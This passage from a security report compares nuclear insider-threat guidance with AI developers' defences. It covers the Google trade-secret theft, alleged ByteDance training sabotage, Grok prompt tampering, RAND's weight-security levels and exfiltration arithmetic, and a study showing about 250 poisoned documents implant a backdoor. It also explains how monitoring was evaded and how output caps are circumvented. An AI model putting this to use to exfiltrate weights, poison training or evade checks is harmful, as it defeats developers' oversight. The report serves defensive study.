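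Protracted theft lets an insider take amounts that are easy to hide, but it also gives the operator more chances to notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee steals 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in 50 trips of 100 grams each. If each exit search has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the material, the overall chance of catching the employee is over 99 percent. If small packages reduce the chance per search to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 40 percent.

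Stock records can help reveal repeated small thefts because the missing amounts add up. An operator that can't detect any single theft of 100 grams may still notice that several kilograms are gone. NSS 13 therefore recommends accounting for nuclear material to deter and detect protracted theft. The same check would not detect copying of model weights, because the originals remain in place.

Sabotage can be slow as well. The IAEA mentions that someone could build defects or hidden devices into a plant during construction to enable later sabotage, and suggests that safety and quality audits could find them. This is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to planting a backdoor in a model. A faster guard force would not help, because the saboteur may have left long before anyone discovers the defect.

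The IAEA gives protracted sabotage much less attention than protracted theft. Its model form has a footnote for thefts that take place over time but no matching one for sabotage. An AI developer might need the opposite emphasis, because a thief can copy a model all at once, whereas a tamperer may have to make several small changes over time.

An insider can be hard to find after sabotage. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). Investigators did learn that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present.

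NTI adds that insiders were involved in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. Cases without known details might differ, but the record is a good reason to include insiders in the baseline for both theft and sabotage.

### The revision of NSS 13

The IAEA is revising NSS 13 for the first time since 2011. The World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Chair's report* (2025) summarizes a meeting of the IAEA's guidance committee and places the new version at step 5 of the drafting process. The committee expected a technical meeting in October 2025 and tentatively planned its own meetings for June and November 2026. In February 2026, NTI still described the revision as under way. Member states normally get 120 days to comment on a draft, so the revision is unlikely to finish quickly.

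Several of NTI's proposals would affect how states describe their adversaries. NTI wants the IAEA's implementing guides to set a minimum threat that includes a well-placed insider and a modest group of well-armed outsiders who can operate as more than one team. Insiders and outsiders might work together. The minimum would also include cyber attacks, drones and plausible methods that nobody has yet used.

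This minimum would apply both to nuclear power plants, where sabotage is the main concern, and to Category I material, which thieves want most. States could still add separate requirements above it, so the proposal does not rule out different baselines. But it suggests that NTI considers the most important attackers similar enough to share a minimum description.

NTI also argues that nuclear security can no longer focus only on non-state terrorists, because states have attacked or threatened nuclear plants during armed conflicts. It acknowledges that these threats fall outside the IAEA's traditional role. If the IAEA includes them, the new guidance could be more useful to AI developers than the NRC's rule, which focuses on non-state attackers.

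NTI wants more research on theft and sabotage of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some advanced reactors, before the IAEA settles the details. This uranium contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, and no quantity of it reaches Category I under the present theft categories. NTI proposes a project in which regulators, operators and technical experts would examine theft, diversion and sabotage of the material at different enrichment levels and in different forms and quantities. The results would inform both the material categories and the design basis threats.

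## Two insiders: the theft of Google's AI secrets and the disruption of training at ByteDance

The two best-known cases at AI developers, like most documented nuclear cases, concern insiders. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, spent almost a year copying confidential files about Google's AI data centres. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly interfered with a model's training in the summer of 2024. The evidence is much stronger against Ding, whom a jury convicted. The accusations against the intern come from anonymous posts and from ByteDance, which later sued him.

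### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so the restriction did not block his access.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets in the case concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets did not include model weights, so a rival who obtained them would still have had to build the machines and train a model.

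Ding pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google account. Prosecutors dated the first upload to May 21, 2022 and the last in this series to May 2, 2023. According to The Wire China, he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months.

Prosecutors alleged in 2025 that he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The Wire China gives a total of more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets.

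Google had software to watch for confidential material leaving its network. Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting stripped out details the software relied on, such as a document's authors and the folder it came from. Google's staff were also unlikely to spot the uploads by eye, because its tools recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

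Repeating small thefts increases an insider's risk only if a later check might catch a method that earlier checks missed. Ding evaded the same check in the same way every time, so uploading a thousand files may have been hardly riskier than uploading ten.

### How Google found out

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, and the security team suspected he meant to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he wanted the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

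Ding still had the earlier files in his first account. He had not told Google that he had served as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, or that he was now running another, called Zhisuan. He took the investigator's call in China, where he was looking for investors.

An intern had scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days that week, including the day of the call. Google had a system for detecting when an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places, but the company missed the discrepancy. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google required them to return to the office. Nuclear regulators classify inside help as active or passive, but neither category quite fits someone who thinks she is doing a colleague a small favour.

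Late that month, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor event in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later, then searched its records of his activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The records had existed throughout, but nobody had had a reason to look at them.

Google's own monitoring caught 66 files, and the outside tip led it to the rest, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft. The tip came just in time. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

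### What the prosecution established

Prosecutors eventually charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of all 14 in January 2026. Both sets of charges covered the same documents, but for espionage the prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. They cited his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

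That did not satisfy the judge, Vince Chhabria, who in August threw out the seven espionage convictions but left the seven for theft in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), or $2,500, according to Miller (2026), a reporter for the legal news service MLex. Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions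 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The damage from the theft is less clear. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. But Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he had downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The theft convictions stand, at least until the appeal, but nobody has shown publicly that a competitor or a government gained anything from the theft.

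Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts matters less for a threat baseline than it did for him, because a court needs proof of intent, while a developer only has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to plan for. Ding seems mainly to have wanted a better career and his own company. But Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputing company, so Google's secrets could have reached the Chinese state without any intelligence service recruiting him.

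Chhabria's description of the theft is not reassuring either, because if a disorganized amateur could copy files for almost a year, a state service would presumably have done better.

### The accusation at ByteDance

The ByteDance case became public in October 2024 through rumours on Chinese social media that a trainee had injected code and altered parameters on a group of processors the company used to train AI. Fortune (2024) reported that some posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and that others described the trainee sitting through meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

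ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, according to the South China Morning Post. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* notes that the company rejected rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and of thousands of affected processors.

More detail came out in November, when ByteDance sued the intern. TechNode (2024), citing a Chinese newspaper, reported the company's claim that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how ByteDance allocated resources. This probably means computing power, though TechNode does not specify. ByteDance said he had disrupted a research project in its commercialization technology team but had not affected official projects or the rest of the business.

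The company asked a district court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Companies in China often sue employees, but a suit against an intern for so much money is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The court accepted the case, but no judgment or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the accusations remain unproven.

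The sum is some evidence of the scale of the damage. ByteDance had a reason to play the incident down in public, but in court it had a reason to claim as much as it could, and it still asked for only about a ninth of the highest rumoured figure. A claimant may leave out losses it can't prove, so the true cost could be higher than the claim, but $10 million looks doubtful.

ByteDance also does not appear to have explained exactly what changed in the code or how it traced the changes to the intern, the two facts in the case from which other developers could have learned the most. If the company's account is right, the intern's actions were model sabotage. Neither the posts nor the lawsuit, as reported, accused the intern of planting a backdoor or making a model serve anyone's interests.

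"Intern" may also understate the person's abilities. Xu (2024) reports in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* that, a week after news of the lawsuit, a paper on image generation that the intern had co-authored won an award from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The work came from ByteDance's commercial products and technology department and Peking University. A company that judged the risk by job title would have underestimated what he could do.

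### Comparing the cases

| | Ding at Google | The intern at ByteDance, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could read confidential technical documents | Could change code in a training project |
| Motive | A new job, then his own company | Anger over the allocation of resources |
| Duration | Almost a year of uploads, and a smaller batch later | Two months |
| First sign of trouble | 66 files going to a personal account | Not public; probably training that went wrong |
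| Recovery | Google took back his laptop and the FBI searched his accounts | ByteDance dismissed him; the team presumably had to repeat work |
| Result | Seven theft convictions, under appeal | A lawsuit with no known outcome |

The two men needed different permissions. Ding only had to read documents and send copies out, so blocking him from changing Google's code would not have prevented the theft. The intern had to be able to change code, and even a perfect system for detecting uploads would not have hindered him.

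Ding's theft did not disrupt his colleagues' work. Sabotage of a training run is more likely to be noticed, because somebody is waiting for the result, but training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons. If the posts about the meetings are accurate, the intern's colleagues knew they had a problem well before they knew that a person was causing it.

The US nuclear rule used to assume a conspiracy of insiders for theft and a single insider for sabotage. The ByteDance accusation fits the sabotage assumption quite well, as it concerns one aggrieved person with the right access. Ding's case doesn't fit the theft assumption, because he did all the copying himself and needed a colleague only to hide where he was.

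In December 2023, Google accepted Ding's signed statement that he had deleted its files, but he still had more than 1,000 of them. Even after the searches, the company could not be sure that no other copy existed. At ByteDance, the team could in principle restore the original code and rerun the training, but it would first have to know which runs the tampering had affected. Otherwise it could not trust two months of experiments, including any that had led it to abandon an idea that worked.

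### Grok's instructions and a hidden recorder

Two episodes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerned the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Neither involved theft or a change to a model's weights. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt for Grok to disregard sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

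In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt and bypassed the company's review process, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

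These are the known insider cases closest to model subversion, because each change made the chatbot push a particular political line. Both rest on xAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check who made the changes or who knew about them. The public noticed both quickly. The May change was hard to miss because Grok raised the subject with people who had asked about something else. A more careful person would have limited the change to questions where a slanted answer looked normal.

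In the most recent case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026 and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the target was confidential conversation, which a baseline limited to weight theft would not cover.

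### The cases nobody finds

None of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026. The cases consist of one proven theft of technical documents, one untested accusation of sabotage, two brief changes to a chatbot's instructions and one pending criminal case. They show that an insider can do harm with ordinary access and no help from a state, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens or whether theft is more common than tampering.

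The known cases are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Ding advertised Google's technology on stage, and Google might otherwise never have looked at his earlier uploads. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance disrupted work that other people cared about. The changes to Grok were visible to anyone who used it. A careful thief could also escape notice, but stolen weights may turn up in a rival's product. Successful subversion produces a model that seems to work properly, so there may be nothing to prompt an investigation.

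The absence of known cases is weak evidence that insiders haven't planted hidden behaviour in models if developers' checks are likely to miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders had tampered with five models and each developer had a 5 percent chance of finding the change. The chance that none of them would find anything is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. With ten models, it would still be about 60 percent. To learn much from the absence of known cases, a developer would need to know how good its checks are, for example by having its own staff plant a change and seeing whether anyone finds it.

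## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard: from stopping theft to protecting integrity as well

None of the insiders in the known cases took a frontier model's weights, but the best-known baseline for AI developers is about preventing such theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to do to stop attackers of different strengths from copying a model. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

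RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It set aside the secrecy of code and training data, as well as the integrity and availability of the model, though it called all of these important. RAND put weights first because they are the product of all a developer's spending on computing, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than the rest, since an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and much of the training data comes from public sources.

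The point about public data is reassuring only where thieves are concerned, because a tamperer can poison the data at its source.

### Five tiers of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection a system needs against attacks in that tier.

| Tier | Who attacks | Level | Some of the measures RAND adds |
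|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Multifactor authentication, a log of access to the weights |
| OC2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, penetration tests by outsiders |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | A few central copies, hardened interfaces, an insider threat programme |
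| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 | Complete isolation from outside networks, formal verification of key hardware |

The tiers describe operations, so the same agency can appear in two of them. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks from its tier but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

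To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, such as by finding a forgotten copy. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or leaked signals, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation from each tier of attacker was to succeed with it against an average tech company. RAND then required defences against a method from the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for the three lower tiers and higher for states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

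Poisoned training data is not among the 38. RAND left it out because it was unlikely to form part of a theft.

Unlike the IAEA's form, RAND's scale has a single dimension, and attackers in each tier can do everything that attackers in lower tiers can do. This makes companies easy to compare, but insiders fit the scale poorly. RAND puts them in OC3 with crime syndicates because the two cost about as much to stop, even though the measures against them only partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, so a developer at that level could keep out most professional hackers and still lose its secrets to someone like Linwei Ding, who relied mainly on copying and pasting.

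RAND dealt with this mixture by putting the measures against both kinds of attacker into SL3. The same approach could work for thieves and tamperers, but someone would first have to list what tamperers do, because RAND's list covers only thieves.

### Controls that depend on size

RAND's most distinctive controls rely on the weights being a very large file that a thief has to get out of the building or the network, so they do little against attackers who aren't trying to steal the weights.

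A developer first reduces the number of copies of its model weights. At SL3, the developer stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies and no more than 50 should have direct access to the weights on an isolated network. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impossible.

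The disagreement matters less if people can work without access to the weights, and most people can. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher can fine-tune a model by sending inputs and corrections through a narrow interface that never shows the weights. The security team still has to check such interfaces for indirect leaks. Even a function that returns only one weight per request would let someone copy the model by calling it a trillion times.

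For research that needs more freedom than that, RAND would let researchers run any code on a machine with a tight cap on its output, or work without restrictions in a room with no outside network, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

At SL4, the cap on data transfer applies to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND gives the example of a yearly total equal to 5 percent of the size of the weights. The developer builds the cap into the hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data faster than the cap allows. A software cap would be easier to install, but RAND assumes that a state may have already broken the software.

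Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by decrypting data only inside a sealed area of the chip that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND wants the encryption key to be generated in that area and never leave it, and the code there to release only the model's answers. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's main processor, and chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

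### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with full use of a 1 gigabit per second connection, which carries 125 megabytes per second, could copy it in about 4.4 hours. If a cap held the thief to 1 megabyte per second, the copy would take about 23 days. RAND's example cap for SL4 would allow 100 gigabytes a year, so the copy would take 20 years.

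The table also includes two shortcuts RAND warns about. A thief may keep only 4 bits of each weight, which still gives decent performance, or take only part of the model.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at two bytes | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 23 days | 20 years |
| All weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days | 5 years |
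| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 35 hours | 15 months |

The middle cap only delays a thief. Twenty-three days is plenty of time to catch one if somebody is watching the traffic, but Google's software missed Ding's uploads for almost a year. A barrier at a nuclear site has the same limitation, since it helps the guards only after an alarm. The strictest cap works even if nobody notices the thief, because the model would be worthless after the 20 years it would take to steal it.

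Limiting output to a hundred gigabytes a year also restricts how a model can be used. That is about 3.2 kilobytes per second, or 800 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token, which is enough for sixteen people to receive answers at once at 50 tokens per second each. A research group might manage with this, but a public chatbot could not. RAND reports a "heated debate" over these limits, in which some experts thought them very useful and almost no burden, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The two camps may have disagreed about the burden because they had different uses in mind.

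RAND's figures for SL3 are also not quite consistent. RAND suggests limiting an interface's output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, but also allowing each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 167 years to take a 2-terabyte file at that rate. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would get 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 percent of the file's size and more than enough for a complete 4-bit copy. Individual quotas are therefore safe only if there is also a strict limit on total output.

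### Ways around the limit

Because a model can be compressed or partially copied, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. The yearly allowance for the 2-terabyte model then falls to 10 gigabytes, and the cap allows fewer than two simultaneous readers.

The problem is worse for small models. The smallest K2 model is 2.2 gigabytes, and 5 percent of that per year is about 3.5 bytes per second, or less than one token per second. RAND concedes that the approach may become untenable if models this small acquire dangerous abilities.

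A thief can also take what a model knows without taking its weights, by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's work on weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker can't extract its weights. He contrasted this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

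Someone could bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so RAND recommends that developers ban personal devices near the machines and remove or seal unused ports. Its list of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which a low-bandwidth connection would not prevent.

Insiders are harder to guard against because some of them run the controls. An employee might approve an improper copy or loosen the cap. RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours. Without the wait, an intruder who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

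RAND also points out that a recruiter can lie to an employee. A foreign service can pose as a campaign for openness if the employee thinks the company is too secretive, or as opponents of fast AI development if the employee is worried about that. This is a problem for a baseline that sorts insiders by motive, because the employee's motive may have nothing to do with the purpose of the theft. For example, an employee who believes they are exposing a scandal could be installing a backdoor.

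RAND's scheme introduces integrity at SL3, as a means of keeping the weights secret. The developer keeps a read-only master copy, or "gold image", of all software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use against it. RAND notes that developers could extend this practice to protect the integrity of the system more broadly. The comparison would detect tampering with a finished checkpoint, which should never change, but not tampering with the training that produced it.

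### Know-how that fits in a head

Two years after its work on weights, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, which are much smaller than weights. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned the best of them could save years.

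The arithmetic above does not help protect insights. An insight might take up ten kilobytes of code and notes, which could be sent in about three seconds at the average rate allowed by a cap of 100 gigabytes a year. Someone could also remember it and repeat it elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for insights to leak, and the experts they consulted rated recruitment and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. Insights can also leak without an attacker, such as when a researcher says too much at a conference.

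The main remedy is compartmentalization, which limits each person and system to part of the information. The lower levels require little beyond good practice. At the upper levels, the developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and whom they talk to, and the authors expect a sharper conflict between security and productivity than there is for weights. Restricting conversation disrupts most people's working day in a way that locking up a file need not.

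The extended scheme keeps RAND's five tiers of attacker and adds a second set of five levels for insights. A developer could then hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it judged the weights to be the likelier target. The two sets are not fully independent, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them. Still, RAND found that one list of defences was not enough even for theft, because the defences needed depend on what is being stolen, even when the attackers are the same.

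Stolen know-how, like a stolen data filter, can also help a tamperer. Thiergart warned in a conference talk, *Security* (2025), that it allows better-informed sabotage. A developer that doesn't try to protect its insights because it thinks protecting them is impossible may make tampering easier.

### The SL5 standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The draft is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

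The SL5 standard covers much more than RAND's first scheme. It protects the most capable models, which each company designates by its own thresholds, and the research and software that would help someone build comparable ones. It also covers the models' inputs, because an attacker could use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor, and their outputs, because an attacker could learn from them. Its stated objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability.

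However, the standard has only one main human adversary for both theft and tampering, a billion-dollar state operation with 1,000 people. It expects such a state either to want the technology for itself or to want to keep a rival from having it, but it does not treat these motives as belonging to a separate thief and saboteur.

Assuming a single adversary for both theft and sabotage is easier to justify at this level than at lower ones, since the same state could attempt either. But the state's aim affects when it attacks. In her talk, Thiergart argued that as China catches up with the United States and releases the weights of its models, both countries gain a reason to sabotage each other's work. By the same logic, a state that already has a comparable model has less reason to steal one. If that is right, the threat of theft may fall while the threat of sabotage rises, and a developer with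 one baseline for both could not easily record the change.

The draft does distinguish between goals in one place, its rules for buildings, which it bases on ICD 705, a US government directive on rooms for highly classified information. A company worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys applies fewer of these rules than one also worried about sabotage, the theft of research secrets, and AI systems acting on their own. Grouping research theft with sabotage is sensible for a building, since an eavesdropper can pick up a research secret through a wall but could hardly collect 2 terabytes of weights that way.

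The SL5 standard would have developers work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the most important models would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", where chips run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how much data can leave an enclave, and anything above the limit would have to be moved on encrypted drives, even between two of the company's own enclaves. That could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the standard lists as an unresolved problem. Drives containing weights would also sometimes be in transit, though a thief would need the keys as well.

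The company puts incoming data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. Software checks everything there for poisoned training data and other hostile content, and people review at least a sample of what it flags. The company also records which version of the software checked which data, so it can recheck the data when the software improves. By then a model may already have trained on the data, and the company would have to decide whether to retrain it.

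The standard protects much better against theft than against tampering. A cap on outgoing data holds even if nobody notices the theft, because it depends on the size of the file. Screening of incoming data fails whenever the software misses something, and a size cap wouldn't help because a poisoned document can be as short as an ordinary one. The standard says that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, which must include the one it is designed to stop, and that it is not known whether a solution will come.

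Tamperers might also prefer to target the network outside the enclaves, where AI models write and run research experiments. The standard allows code there that hasn't had full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges, which is a reasonable concession to speed. But someone who wanted to spoil a company's research rather than steal its weights might do enough damage by altering the results of those experiments.

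Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* widened the aim of SL5 from preventing theft to also preventing malicious modification and sabotage. This change seems not to have been fully worked through, because the AI-specific attacks in the paper are still the five from 2024, which include distillation and compromised machine-learning software but not poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne also use RAND's levels in their proposal, but write separate integrity protections for them.

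### Whether anyone can stop a state

Some people think that no company can keep a determined state from stealing its models, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls them security doomers and concedes that they have a good deal of evidence. An attacker needs only one way in and can try many. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. The United States and Israel sabotaged a heavily protected Iranian enrichment plant in the Stuxnet operation, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

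Brundage thinks that a company whose rivals are a few months behind cannot accept a security measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor. AI Frontiers gives some reasons to expect both. By some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might never finish checking many of them. One policy researcher said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota will go to work for a start-up instead.

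Brundage proposes a narrower goal in reply, because he doubts that a company can protect most of its research secrets, which people carry in their heads and can pass on in a sentence or two. He would concentrate on the weights of the most important models, because they are large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. He compares them to the private keys behind secure web connections, which companies keep in vaults while billions of people rely on them every day. Governments could pay for research into confidential computing and safe interfaces, so that no company would have to bear the whole expense. The protection only has to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one.

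This is convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, where strict limits on output are bearable, but less so for a model that serves the public. Brundage regards leaks through public services as a solvable technical problem and thinks people overstate what distillation can achieve, but Nevo's comparison with cryptography suggests that the solution could be a long way off. The evidence is inconclusive. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 was enough against any attacker to those who thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Outsiders rarely hear of such operations, whether they succeed or fail.

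Brundage's argument about theft does not carry over to tampering. The Stuxnet attackers needed to get a program into the plant, but they did not need to get anything large out. The comparison of costs does not apply to tampering either. A thief who could train an equally good model for a billion dollars has no reason to spend two billion on stealing one. But training another model would not make a rival's model fail, so the cost of training doesn't limit what the attack is worth to a saboteur.

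### Where developers stand in 2026

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun SL4, while some were much further behind. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, which do not publish this information, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, most developers had yet to complete SL3, the first level that covers insiders.

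As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of that level, and on the present path companies will probably automate much of their AI research before they reach it. MATS, a research training programme, says in its profile of Thiergart that the task force's staff are building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, calls for a small government and industry pilot to find out whether advanced measures are workable for running models and what they cost.

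Official standards are also at an early stage. NIST has drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centres, SP 800-239, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. For a workshop in July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 standard and on an SL3 standard from RAND, followed by another RAND talk titled "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes". The title weakly suggests that RAND is paying more attention to integrity, which it had put outside its scope two years earlier.

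The gap is clearest for checkpoints, which are targets for both theft and tampering. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them.

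## Experiments in poisoning training data and finding planted loyalties

RAND's strictest controls against theft depend on model weights being large, but a tamperer who poisons training data has much less data to move. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a simple backdoor requires very little poisoned data, and that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for will often miss a planted loyalty.

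### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, which also published its own account. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

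The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text, and they ran every combination three times to guard against a chance result.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, poisoning the largest model would take 260 million tokens, and poisoning a frontier model would take far more. Larger models would therefore be safer simply because they are trained on more data.

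The backdoor in this experiment made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training. They compared the perplexity of each model's text, a measure of its unpredictability, with and without the phrase. A rise of 50 points meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 points at every model size, and the text stayed normal when the phrase was absent. 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

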